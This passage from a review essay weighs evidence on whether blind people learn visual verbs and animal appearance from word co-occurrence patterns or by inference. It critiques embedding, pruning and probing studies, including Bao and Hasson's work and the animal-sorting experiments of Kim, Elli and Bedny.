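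The results with embeddings weaken the argument from other tasks, because word vectors also predict how people perform on those tasks. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples, such as how much hearing one word speeds up the recognition of another, and which words people falsely remember having heard. A measure based only on word patterns would therefore pass the same check. The finding about brain regions concerns reasoning about whole sentences, so it doesn't show what people do when they rate "peek" against "stare" a few seconds after rating something else. Sighted people might also rely on remembered word patterns in a survey of 2,041 pairs, in which case similar brain activity in blind and sighted people wouldn't be evidence either way. The results with embeddings don't affect the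 argument from definitions.

Lewis and colleagues read Bedny and her co-authors as explaining blind people's knowledge by explicit inference, as in the example of the complaint about being stared at all through lunch. FastText only adjusts numbers to predict neighbouring words and never draws a conclusion from a sentence, yet its vectors correlate with blind people's ratings at 0.63. Lewis and colleagues accept that everybody reasons, sighted or blind, but they claim that a learner could pick up much of this knowledge without reasoning, because it is already present in the patterns of language.

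The predictions show that text contains some of the information in the verb ratings. They don't show that blind people learned it from text, since the vectors fit the sighted ratings almost as well, and nobody thinks that sighted people learned "sparkle" only from word patterns. A simpler explanation for the fit is that mostly sighted people wrote the text, and they chose verbs according to what the verbs mean to them. Anyone who understands the verbs as the writers do, however they learned them, will give ratings that partly match the vectors.

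The published correlations allow a rough calculation of how much the vectors leave out. Suppose blind and sighted people agreed only about things that the vectors also capture. Once one removed the part of each group's ranking that the vectors predict, what remained of the two rankings would be unrelated. The formula for the correlation that remains is

(0.90 − 0.63 × 0.59) / √((1 − 0.63²)(1 − 0.59²)) = 0.84

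Here 0.90 is the correlation between the blind and sighted ratings, and the other two figures are the correlations of each group's ratings with the vectors. The two groups therefore still agree closely on the light verbs after the contribution of the Wikipedia vectors is removed. Blind speakers know a lot about these verbs that this method did not extract from Wikipedia.

The rest could still come from language. A better method might find more of it in the same text, and blind people also hear conversations, which differ from an encyclopaedia. Bedny and colleagues call language a likely rich source of information about visual verbs, and give the example of someone who hears that one light "flashed on and off" and another "glowed". A listener who understands the first sentence learns that flashing is intermittent, while a model that only tracks words learns that "flash" appears with "on and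 off", but both will end up putting "flash" closer to "flicker" than to "glow".

The disagreement is narrower than it looks from the letter. Both sides think that blind people learn visual verbs largely through language, but they differ over what listeners do with the sentences. Even that difference is somewhat blurred, because, as Anceresi and colleagues point out, a model without a mechanism for inference can still produce something like inference. For example, word vectors can complete the analogy "Berlin is to Germany as Rome is to what?" And if "crow" and "sparrow" are both near "bird", their closeness is a reason to expect that what is true of one is true of the other.

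The experiment used common verbs, for which either kind of learner has had plenty of examples, so the ratings can't settle the matter. Rare words would distinguish the two better. Suppose a blind person who doesn't know the word "scintillate" hears once that it means to flash many times in quick succession. Someone who understands the explanation could immediately rate the verb as close to "flicker" and far from "glow". A single sentence would hardly change word2vec's vector for the verb.

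### Do blind people follow text more closely?

If blind people learn from language what sighted people learn partly by looking, their answers should match the patterns in text more closely than sighted people's answers do. Several researchers have tested this prediction, mostly with Italian speakers and words other than visual verbs.

Anceresi and colleagues re-analysed an experiment with 21 people who were born blind or lost their sight before the age of three, and 21 sighted people of the same ages and education. The participants heard real and invented words in a synthetic voice and pressed a key to say whether each word was real. The real words were 120 adjectives, a third of them abstract, a third visual, and a third connected with several senses. Every item came up twice, making 480 trials.

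People recognise a word faster if many words resemble it in meaning. The researchers measured this resemblance with fastText vectors based on about 11 billion words of Italian. They defined an adjective's neighbourhood density as its average cosine with its five nearest neighbours among the 20,000 most common words in Italian film subtitles. Both groups responded faster to words in denser neighbourhoods, and the effect was larger for blind people (p = 0.047). The slope for the logarithm of response time was −0.37 for blind people and −0.25 for sighted people, so a rise of 0.1 in density makes a response about 3.6% faster for blind people and 2.5% faster for sighted people.

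This supports the prediction, but not strongly. The p-value is barely below the usual threshold, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. The task also requires only recognising a word, not knowing its meaning in detail. If blind people use language to make up for missing sight, the extra effect should be largest for the visual adjectives, but the analysis didn't test that because it estimated a single density effect for each group across all three kinds of word. The effect might instead arise because blind people are more practised at listening, which would explain little about how they learned "shiny".

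For *Embodied language of emotions*, Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023) telephoned 126 Italians and asked in which parts of the body they felt each of 15 emotions, such as anger, envy and pride. The answers covered 14 parts, including the head, the chest area and the hands, so each group's answers make a table of 210 counts. They compared these tables with the cosines between the embeddings of the Italian words for the emotions and the body parts, which measure, for example, how closely "anger" is associated with "hands" in text.

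| Group | People | Correlation with text |
|---|---|---|
| Blind from birth | 31 | 0.38 |
| Blind later in life | 32 | 0.37 |
| Partially sighted | 32 | 0.40 |
| Sighted | 31 | 0.29 |

All three groups with impaired sight matched the text significantly better than sighted people did (p = 0.028, 0.043 and 0.004, in the order of the table), and the three did not differ significantly from each other. This fits poorly with the idea that language compensates for missing sight. If it did, people who can still see a little should fall between blind and sighted people, but they had the highest correlation.

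A second analysis allowed for some body parts and some emotions coming up more often than others. For example, people may mention the head for nearly every emotion, and "head" may also be close to most emotion words in text. A plain correlation would count that as a match, even if the emotions people linked most to the head were not the ones closest to it in text. Only people blind from birth followed the text significantly more closely than sighted people (p = 0.003). The difference was not significant for people who had lost their sight later (p = 0.08), and there was essentially none for the partially sighted (p = 0.95). When an emotion and a body part are closer in text by 0.1, sighted people mention the pairing an estimated 18% more often and people blind from birth an estimated 46% more often.

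The more careful analysis fits the prediction better because it singles out the people who have never seen. But blind people feel anger in their bodies as directly as anyone else, so they aren't learning from language about something they can't perceive. Giraud and colleagues suggest that sighted people also learn about emotions by watching other people's faces and gestures. That may be right, but their data can't show it. The groups' answers were also very similar, with every pair of groups correlating at 0.79 or more, about twice as high as any group's correlation with the text.

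*Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) adds little here. It used recordings of 22 blind and 26 sighted Italians who had described each of a series of words for a minute. The researchers expected blind people to search their memory for concrete things, such as penguins, much as everyone searches for abstract ones, because blind people know both largely through language. They used a language model's embeddings to measure how far each new item moved the description on, classed each step as large or small, and used the mix of the two to measure unpredictability, or entropy. Sighted people's descriptions of emotions were less predictable than their descriptions of animals, fruit and vegetables. The difference between abstract and concrete words was much smaller for blind people, and "penguin" got one of their higher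 entropy scores.

The problem is that the researchers judged whether a step was large by comparing it with the median step in the same description, and by definition about half of the steps are at or above the median. Unless some steps are exactly equal, the measure depends only on the number of steps. It is 1 for any even number, 0.92 for three, and 0 for one. If the researchers calculated it as they describe, the differences between groups must come largely from how many very short descriptions people gave, which is not evidence about the order in which they searched. Even without this problem, the study would bear on the prediction only indirectly, because it uses embeddings to measure variety in people's descriptions and never compares what people said about a word with the information about it in texts.

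The verb ratings test the prediction on words that blind people can't learn by perceiving what the words describe, and the results are mixed. For light verbs, GloVe fitted the blind ratings clearly better (0.64) than the sighted ones (0.49). For verbs of seeing, it fitted the sighted ratings better (0.69, against 0.56 for the blind ratings). Of the other five classes, GloVe fitted the sighted ratings slightly better in four and fitted both groups almost equally well for motion.

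The letter's correlations for light verbs, 0.63 for blind and 0.59 for sighted people, also differ in the predicted direction, but the gap is small. Giraud and colleagues compared their groups with Williams's test, which is meant for two correlations that share one set of scores. For the letter's correlations, it gives a p-value of about 0.3. The larger gap with GloVe would easily be significant. However, the test treats all 105 pairs as independent, although each verb appears in 14 of them, so one or two verbs with odd vectors could produce a gap that large, or the opposite gap for verbs of seeing.

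Someone who favours the language-based account might argue that only the light verbs are a fair test, because blind people have some contact with looking, since other people look at them and react to what they see, while a glimmer hardly affects them. On the light verbs, blind people's ratings were closer to the text with both sets of vectors. This explanation is possible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and it doesn't account for the 2019 data on touch and sound verbs. Blind people agreed with each other about these verbs more than sighted people did. More consistent ratings are easier for any model to match, so if blind people also relied more on text statistics, GloVe should have fitted their ratings better than sighted people's. It fitted them slightly worse on all three classes.

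## Searching embeddings for differences between blind and sighted speakers

The correlations between GloVe and people's ratings in the previous section used all 300 numbers in each word's vector. Bao and Hasson looked for the numbers, or dimensions, that best reproduce each group's ratings. They found that these often differ between blind and sighted people, and concluded that blindness reorganises what some everyday verbs mean. On their account, blind people connect verbs of motion, and verbs for the sounds of people and animals such as "whimper", more strongly with social and mental matters than sighted people do. They also think that blind people connect much less information with verbs of finding out, such as "learn". If they are right, blind and sighted people understand some verbs differently even though their 2019 ratings agree closely.

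Bao and Hasson presented the paper in May 2024 at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. No later version seems to have appeared, and the University of Trento's repository lists only the workshop paper.

### Pruning

GloVe learns from text on every subject, so many of its dimensions may have little to do with how people compare the members of one small class. Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, found an example in vehicles. In text, vehicles differ in how often words like "driver" and "driving" occur near them, but people don't seem to rely on this much when they judge which vehicles are alike. The researchers' remedy, supervised pruning, uses people's ratings to decide which dimensions to keep. It has four steps:

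1. Compute the cosine for every pair of words from all 300 dimensions, and the rank correlation (rho) between the cosines and the ratings.
2. Remove one dimension, see how far rho falls, and put the dimension back. Do this for all 300, and rank them by the size of the fall.
3. Start again with no dimensions, add them one at a time from the top of the ranking, and compute rho after each addition.
4. Find the point where rho was highest, and keep the dimensions added up to then.

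For example, if rho is 0.49 with all 300 dimensions and 0.47 without the seventeenth, that dimension scores 0.02. If rho is instead 0.50 without it, the dimension scores −0.01 and goes near the bottom of the list.

Flechas Manrique and her co-authors tested this method on eight categories of nouns. On words not used in the selection, the pruned vectors fitted people's ratings better in all eight, and significantly so in seven. For birds, rho rose from 0.20 to 0.37. The method therefore finds a real signal, at least for nouns.

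Bao and Hasson applied the method to the verb ratings of the 24 blind and 20 sighted participants who had finished the whole survey. They ran it separately for each group and each of the seven classes of verbs, which gave 14 sets of dimensions. The fits improved greatly. For light verbs, rho rose from 0.64 to 0.88 in the blind group and from 0.49 to 0.85 in the sighted group, not far below the human ceilings of 0.93 and 0.91.

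These figures overstate how well the method works, because Bao and Hasson used the same ratings to choose the dimensions and to measure the fit. They acknowledge this and also ran a stricter test. They left out one verb, chose dimensions using the pairs among the remaining verbs, and calculated rho only for the pairs containing the omitted verb. They repeated this for every verb and averaged the results. For comparison, they ran the same test with the same number of randomly chosen dimensions as pruning had kept.

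| Verbs | Blind, all 300 | Blind, kept | Blind, random | Sighted, all 300 | Sighted, kept | Sighted, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Giving off light | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Finding out | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Touching | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Ways of moving | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
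| Sounds of people and animals | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Sounds of objects | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On new pairs, the gain for light verbs shrinks to 0.06 for blind people and 0.12 for sighted people. For the sounds of objects, pruning raised rho from 0.10 to 0.60 for blind people and from 0.16 to 0.64 for sighted people on the pairs used for pruning, but none of this gain carried over to new pairs. Pruning can therefore bring scores on the original pairs fairly close to the human ceiling without learning anything general, so comparing those scores with the ceiling is of little use.

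Bao and Hasson list three cases in which the kept dimensions failed on new pairs: the sounds of objects for both groups, and the sounds of people and animals for blind people. The table contains a fourth case, verbs of motion, where the dimensions kept for blind people did worse (0.29) than all 300 together (0.35), although they beat random ones. This matters because two of the three main claims about blind people concern motion and the sounds of people and animals.

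The clearest success was with touch verbs, whose ratings plain cosines had hardly predicted. With the kept dimensions, rho on new pairs rose to 0.40 for blind people and 0.38 for sighted people. So the GloVe vectors do contain information about how "stroke" differs from "prod", mixed in with much that is irrelevant.

### How much the sets overlap

To find out whether two sets of kept dimensions are alike, Bao and Hasson used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the total size of the two sets:

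Dice(U, V) = 2|U ∩ V| / (|U| + |V|)

Two sets of four dimensions with three in common score 6/8, or 0.75. If one set was larger, Bao and Hasson kept only its highest-ranked members, so that both sets had the same size k. The coefficient is then the number of shared dimensions divided by k.

Two random sets will share some dimensions by chance, and larger sets will share more. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* gives the expected number of shared dimensions for two random sets of size k out of n as k²/n. With 300 dimensions, this is k²/300, so the Dice coefficient expected by chance is k/300. This still holds when the larger set is cut down, because each class's ranking depends only on how much a dimension helps with that class's own ratings, so a dimension that ranks high for one class has no built-in advantage in another.

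| Comparison | k | Reported overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light verbs, blind and sighted | 55 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Finding out and seeing, sighted | 126 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Finding out and seeing, blind | 25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

For light verbs, 49 of the 55 dimensions are the same, an overlap far above chance. This is expected if blind and sighted people compare these verbs in much the same way.

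Bao and Hasson draw another conclusion from the other two rows. They call 0.42 a strong overlap, contrast it with the near absence of overlap for blind people, and infer that verbs of finding out have a stronger visual component for sighted people. But 0.42 is exactly what two random sets of this size would give. The two sets are also the largest of the 14, so this pair would be expected to have the highest overlap even if pruning had picked dimensions at random. For blind people, 0.04 means one shared dimension out of 25, when about two would be expected by chance. Two random sets of 25 would share one dimension or none about 36% of the time.

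Kuncheva proposes an index that corrects for chance overlap. It subtracts the expected overlap from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible value of that difference, so identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0. Light verbs score 0.87. The overlap between finding out and seeing scores 0.00 for sighted people and −0.05 for blind people, which leaves no difference between the groups to explain.

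The chance figure is only approximate, because some GloVe dimensions contain larger numbers than others and may rank unusually high or low in every class. Many of the overlaps between different classes were 0.05 or less, although even the smallest sets should reach 0.08 by chance. An overlap of 0.42 could be somewhat high for this procedure. Pruning on scrambled ratings would show how much overlap the procedure produces when the ratings contain no real pattern.

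Nineteen dimensions appeared in none of the 14 sets. Their highest-scoring words include "election", "minister" and "arrested", and Bao and Hasson point out that such topics have nothing to do with the verbs. However, even if each class's selection were random, sets of these sizes would leave out between about 6 and 25 dimensions, depending on how much the blind and sighted sets for each class overlap.

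### Probing

Two different sets of dimensions can carry the same information, so Bao and Hasson used probing to find out what each set contains. In language-model research, probing usually means training a simple program to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers inside a model. If the predictions are good, the numbers carry information about the property.

The properties came from the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues, who published ratings of 535 English words on 65 properties in 2016. The properties belong to 14 areas, including vision, taste, movement, emotion, social life and cognition. For an earlier set of 242 words, described in *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features*, people rated from 0 to 6, for example, how much they think of a chair as having a fixed location. According to *A test of indirect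 grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, the 535 words consist of 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives, including "irony", "snub" and "shiny". Bao and Hasson kept 534 of them, because the word "used" appeared twice.

For blind people's ratings of verbs of finding out, pruning kept 25 of GloVe's 300 dimensions. Bao and Hasson fitted a regression that predicts a word's 65 ratings from the 25 corresponding numbers in its GloVe vector. They fitted it on 533 of the 534 words, used it to predict the ratings of the remaining word, and repeated this until they had predictions for every word. They did the same with the 126 dimensions kept for sighted people, then tested which set predicted the real ratings with smaller errors in each of the 14 areas.

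For verbs of finding out, the sighted set predicted significantly better in all 14 areas. Bao and Hasson conclude that sighted people draw on richer information when they think about these verbs. For the sounds of people and animals, the blind set predicted better in all 14 areas. Bao and Hasson suggest that blind people learn more about others' states of mind from moans and whimpers than sighted people do. For verbs of motion, the blind set predicted better in 13 areas, with clear advantages for social life and cognition.

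### Larger sets predict better

A regression with 126 inputs will usually predict better than one with 25. The next table lists the size of each set and the number of areas where it predicted better, whether or not the difference was significant.

| Verbs | Kept, blind | Kept, sighted | Areas where blind set is better | Areas where sighted set is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | 25 | 126 | 0 | 14 |
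| Seeing | 113 | 149 | 0 | 14 |
| Giving off light | 55 | 94 | 0 | 14 |
| Sounds of people and animals | 88 | 62 | 14 | 0 |
| Ways of moving | 57 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| Touching | 60 | 59 | 12 | 2 |
| Sounds of objects | 32 | 32 | 6 | 8 |

In five classes, one set is clearly larger than the other, and the larger set gives the better prediction in 69 of the 70 comparisons. The exception is movement-related properties for verbs of motion, where the two sets practically tied. In the two classes with sets of equal size, the differences are smaller. Five are significant for touch, all in favour of the blind set, and one is significant for the sounds of objects.

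Other results in the paper fit the same explanation. All 300 dimensions together predicted the Binder ratings better than any of the 14 sets, and the three sets that came closest were the largest, with 113, 126 and 149 dimensions. Bao and Hasson also compressed each set like a computer file, found that all shrank by about the same proportion, and concluded that larger sets contain more information.

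They argue that the number of dimensions can't be the only cause of the probing results. Their main example is touch, where the two sets have 60 and 59 dimensions, yet the blind set predicts better, especially for cognition. They add that the sighted sets for motion and for the sounds of objects both have 32 dimensions but predict different things well.

This shows that a set's content matters as well as its size, which is hardly in doubt. It doesn't show that content caused the differences in the five classes where size also differed, or that the difference for touch is unusual. Any two different sets of 60 dimensions will carry somewhat different information, and with 534 words even small differences in error can be statistically significant. The paper doesn't establish whether the touch sets differ more than two random sets of 60 would.

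A better defence would be that the size of a set is itself a finding. If sighted people consider more aspects of "investigate" and "notice" when they compare them, reproducing their ratings might take more dimensions. Correcting for size would then remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

This defence works only if the sizes are stable, and they aren't. With all the verbs of finding out included, pruning kept 25 dimensions for blind people and 126 for sighted people. When Bao and Hasson left out one verb at a time, the averages were 74 and 84, so the gap shrank from 101 dimensions to 10. For light verbs the order reverses, from 55 and 94 to 99 and 80, and it also reverses for verbs of seeing. The blind sets remain larger for motion (75 and 60) and for the sounds of people and animals (67 and 59), but the dimensions kept for blind people did not do clearly better on new pairs than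 all 300 in either class. Even the equal sizes for touch are partly luck, since the averages are 76 and 58.

The last step of pruning probably explains the instability. In an invented example, rho climbs to 0.740 with 25 dimensions, stays between 0.72 and 0.739 for the next hundred, and then drops. Pruning keeps 25, where rho is highest. If slightly different ratings raised the value at 126 dimensions to 0.741, pruning would keep 126, although the two curves would be almost identical. Flechas Manrique and her co-authors found a similar jump with nouns. For sports, pruning kept an average of 101 dimensions when they left out one sport at a time, but only about 60 when they included all the sports. Kuncheva warns that when many different subsets are about equally good, showing experts only one may mislead them about what matters.

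### Words are not people

Bao and Hasson say that the probing results don't reflect overfitting, because each prediction is for a word the regression hadn't used. That is true of the regression, but they had already chosen the dimensions using all the verb ratings, including any chance patterns in them. Testing on words that weren't involved in that choice can't remove the effect of those patterns.

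The significance tests have a related problem because they treat the 534 words as the sample. They show that the difference between two particular sets of dimensions would probably hold for other words, but a claim about blindness has to hold for other people. If a different 24 blind people had taken part, pruning might have kept different dimensions, and the tests don't allow for that. The largest t-value in the paper, 14, therefore shows only that 126 particular dimensions predict visual properties better than 25 others, not that the two groups of people differ.

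The ratings make a large reorganisation unlikely. Pruning uses only the participants' ratings, so any difference it finds must come from a difference in the ratings. Two groups who gave identical ratings for different reasons would end up with identical sets. Bao and Hasson report some of the greatest changes in meaning for verbs of motion and verbs of finding out. But in the 2019 study, Bedny and colleagues found that individual blind and sighted participants did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with a separate sighted reference group on either class (p = 0.97 for motion, p = 0.34 for finding out). These results can't rule out a subtle difference, but a thorough reorganisation would probably lower blind people's agreement with sighted people.

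Even if the dimensions kept for blind people's motion verbs are better at predicting how social a word is, that doesn't show that blind people think of social life when they compare those verbs. The prediction was about words like "gratitude" and "snub", not "hobble" and "saunter". A dimension can help to separate "hobble" from "strut" and also happen to separate social nouns from others. Similarly, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that extracting a property from a language model's numbers with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Blind people do choose to say more about the path when they describe movement, but that has no obvious connection with social meaning.

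### The controls that are missing

The most important missing analysis is a probe with sets of equal size. It would have been easy to add, since Bao and Hasson cut down the larger set to calculate the overlaps, and Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2023) did the same for their probes. They used only the 60 highest-ranked dimensions for each category of nouns, stating that this made the comparison fair.

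Sets of equal size would still need to be compared with random sets. Belinkov reports that even random features can support surprisingly good predictions, so a probe's score is hard to interpret alone. The comparison needs many random sets because results can vary widely between them. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a study of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, keeping just three random directions of the model's internal representation sometimes preserved its full accuracy and sometimes ruined it. For the verbs, one would draw perhaps a thousand random pairs of 60-dimension sets and count how often the two sets in a pair differ by as much as the touch sets do.

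For this to be evidence about people, one would also have to rerun the whole procedure on groups that don't differ in sight. One could randomly divide the 44 participants into groups of 24 and 20 many times. If such groups often produced sets as different as 25 and 126, the difference for verbs of finding out would not be evidence of an effect of blindness. Another check would be to replace the blind group's ratings with those of the sighted reference group. All the ratings needed already exist.

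The claims about motion, animal and human sounds, and finding out remain unsupported until someone runs these analyses, though they could still be true. Touch is the best candidate for a real difference, because the sets are the same size and the kept dimensions work on new pairs in both groups. Only the improved predictions for touch and the overlap of 0.89 for light verbs don't depend on the missing controls, and both concern what blind and sighted people have in common.

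Having blind and sighted people rate "hobble", "moan" and "learn" on Binder's 65 properties would test more directly whether their associations differ. Speed, Poort and colleagues collected similar ratings from 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers, asking about the sensory side of words' meanings. Bao and Hasson object that researchers choose the properties in such a survey, and that some may be irrelevant to how people compare the verbs. But their own probe also relies on 65 properties that researchers chose, and direct ratings would at least be about the verbs.

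## Animal appearance and colour: learned from word patterns or by inference?

Blind and sighted people rate light verbs so similarly that the ratings can't show whether blind people learned the verbs by tracking which words occur together, by remembering what sighted people say about lights, or by drawing conclusions from it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only where blind people's knowledge has gaps, as it does for animals. Blind adults know a lot about how animals look, but they agree with sighted people far more about some features than others, and they make mistakes that sighted people don't.

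### Sorting thirty animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of about the same age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Probably few of the blind participants had touched a live elephant or killer whale, so much of what they know about such animals presumably comes from language.

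Sorting produces a similarity matrix, like ratings do. For each pair of animals, the entry is the share of people who put both in the same pile. The researchers correlated the matrices of the two groups, and also correlated each person with the sighted group:

| Sorted by | Blind and sighted groups | Typical sighted person with sighted group | Typical blind person with sighted group | Ease of putting into words |
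|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The figures for individuals are on Fisher's z scale, so they are somewhat higher than plain correlations. The gap between blind and sighted individuals is significant for texture and colour but not for shape (p = 0.13). With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap in shape. The colour gap is clear. Sighted people put the pig and the flamingo in a pink pile, and the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white one. Blind people made no such piles, and none of them sorted colours as a sighted person might.

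The last column comes from the labels that sighted participants gave their piles. Kim and her co-authors scored the labels with Simpson's Diversity Index, which is roughly the chance that two labels drawn at random are the same. If ten people label the flamingo's pile and eight say "pink" while two say "red", the index is (8×7 + 2×1) / (10×9) = 0.64. If all ten give different labels, it is 0. Labels for colour were one or two words long, and people mostly chose the same ones. Labels for shape were long and varied, and often fitted several piles, as "four legs" does.

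Locke imagined a blind person learning from others that marigolds are yellow. If blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering such descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about the features that are easiest to describe. Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, which was the easiest to describe, and most about shape, which was the hardest.

### Inferring looks from kind

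Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people infer an animal's appearance from its kind, for example concluding that a crow has feathers because it is a bird. A few such rules cover the shape and texture of most animals, but they don't work for colour, since crows, swans and flamingos are all birds and have different colours.

The best evidence that blind people infer animals' appearance comes from their mistakes. Asked whether various animals have skin, fur, scales or feathers, 30% of blind participants chose fur for the elephant, 45% for the rhino and 50% for the hippo. Nearly all sighted participants chose skin. Most mammals have fur, so fur is a sensible guess for anyone who knows only that a hippo is a mammal. Blind participants were no more likely than sighted ones to choose fur for birds. For sharks, 55% of blind participants chose scales, while 75% of sighted participants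 chose skin. Scales was the correct answer, but sharks' scales are too fine to see easily.

In another task, participants heard the names of three animals and picked the one whose shape differed most from the others. For a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Among blind people, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. For a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, most sighted people picked the wolf, while most blind people picked the gorilla.

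The researchers also compared the sorting matrices with the evolutionary distances between the animals. For shape, the correlation was 0.50 in the blind group and 0.45 in the sighted group, and for texture it was 0.56 and 0.48. For colour, it was 0.21 in the blind group and 0.03 in the sighted group. Blind people apparently relied on an animal's kind to some extent to infer its colour when they lacked better information, though much less than for shape or texture.

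Averages make blind people's knowledge look more precise than it usually was. When participants ordered 13 animals by size, the average order was nearly identical in the two groups. But individual blind people agreed with the order given by a separate sighted group only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted individuals. Blind people knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently put bears above cows. Blind individuals also varied a lot. For shape, texture, height and size, more than 30% of them made judgments that Kim and colleagues could not distinguish from those of sighted people.

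Locke offers one of two rival explanations for the difference between shape and colour. In his view, blind people have felt round things, so "round" means much the same to them as to anyone else, whereas "white" gives them only a link between two words. Toy animals would add to the advantage for shape, since they have the right shape but their colour can't be felt. Kim and colleagues admit that their data can't rule out Locke's explanation, but they point to what blind people know about colours in general and about verbs like "sparkle". The verbs are the stronger evidence, because blind people can't touch a glimmer or the colour white, yet they rate light verbs much as sighted people do.

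The other is that the blind participants knew less about animals. They rated the animals as less familiar than sighted participants did (2.6 against 3.3 on a four-point scale). They also differed from sighted people when sorting animals by diet, which has little to do with looks, and this gap (0.36 against 0.57) was larger than the one for shape. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the disagreement about texture, but it can't explain the much larger gap for colour, or why blind people's errors went towards what is typical of the animal's kind.

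### Goldfish with feathers

Lewis and colleagues wrote the letter that contains their light-verb result mainly in response to the animal study. They used word vectors to run versions of the sorting tasks. For texture, for example, they measured whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The results correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and, more weakly, colour, and matched animals to skin, fur, scales or feathers far better than chance. The same vectors captured which animals are related. Lewis and colleagues asked how blind people learn that an ostrich is a bird in the first place, and argued that patterns in language supply this knowledge too.

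Kim, Elli and Bedny, in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that they had never meant to deny that language was the source of blind people's knowledge of appearance. They objected to the idea that blind people learn that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" occurs in the same sort of text as "fur". They pointed out that on every feature, blind and sighted people were more like each other than like the model. The model also made errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers.

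That error is informative because inference from kind can't produce it. A learner who knows that goldfish are fish, and who applies rules about fish, may go wrong about sharks but will never conclude that goldfish have feathers. The error is weaker evidence about text in general, because "scales" can also mean weighing devices or musical exercises, so the word's vector is probably far from that of "fish". A model that could tell the senses apart might get goldfish right without doing anything more like reasoning.

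For texture, Lewis and colleagues report a significant correlation between the model and people's judgments, while Kim and colleagues write that the model agrees with people on shape but not texture. A weak correlation could fit both descriptions, and the reported correlations for the animal sorting were all modest, about 0.4 or less.

The mistakes about hippos could also come from word patterns, so they don't settle the matter in favour of inference. Similar words have similar vectors, so a model that places "hippo" near other mammals, most of which are near "fur", will also tend to treat hippos as furry. The animal study compared inference from kind with remembered descriptions, and the hippo mistakes are evidence against remembered descriptions. But Lewis and colleagues were defending a third possibility, that a learner generalises from similar words to similar things without remembering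 any particular sentence or applying a rule.

The letters interpret the same colour result in opposite ways. Anceresi and colleagues report that the vectors predicted blind people's colour judgments but not those of sighted people, and take this as a sign that blind people rely more on the patterns of language. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's scores and blind participants' judgments both reflected what kind of animal each was, so the two agreed for a reason unrelated to colour words. One could check this by removing the effect of evolutionary distance from both sets of scores and seeing whether they still correlate, but neither letter does so.

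### White elephants and pink panthers

The argument against learning from descriptions assumes that people do say what is easy to put into words. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis tested this in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, using a 750-million-word collection of film and television subtitles. They counted how often each of the 30 animals occurred with a colour, both in phrases like "black crow" and in statements like "crows are black". For 23 of the 30 animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one, and only a quarter of all the colour mentions were typical. "Elephant" occurred more often with "white" than with "gray".

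Speakers don't bother to mention what everyone knows, so they rarely talk about a round ball or a gray elephant. Blind people's uncertainty about colour is therefore what one would expect if they learned from the unhelpful descriptions they hear. This removes Kim and colleagues' main argument against such learning, since how easily people can describe something when asked is a poor guide to how often they do.

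In their reply, *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) used the co-occurrence counts as evidence against any account based on them. Many of the mentions did not describe the animal's colour. Some referred to the Pink Panther or the Red Lion Hotel, and some that paired hippos with pink came from the belief that hippos make pink milk. When blind participants labelled their colour piles, they still gave an animal its typical colour more often than an atypical one. Someone relying only on which words occur together would have done the opposite for most of the animals.

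Kim and colleagues think that blind listeners interpret what they hear. A speaker who says "this crow is white" probably mentions the colour because crows usually aren't white. A listener who understands this learns that most crows aren't white, whereas a count of which words occur together would link crows with white. But this reply partly concedes the opposing view. Nothing about being a bear makes a polar bear white, so a blind person who knows its colour must have learned it from what someone said, however carefully they interpreted it. Inference from an animal's kind therefore can't fully explain what blind people know about animal colour.

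Ostarek and colleagues also argue that the inference account is circular, because people have to learn kinds from language too. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The account would be circular if people had to know that ostriches have feathers to find out that they are birds, but a blind person can hear that an ostrich is a bird and infer that it has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. The objection does show that the word "language" is too broad for this debate. All the parties agree that language is the source of this knowledge, but they disagree about whether a learner takes from it statements about looks, statements about kinds, or patterns in which words occur together.

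### What blind people know about colours themselves

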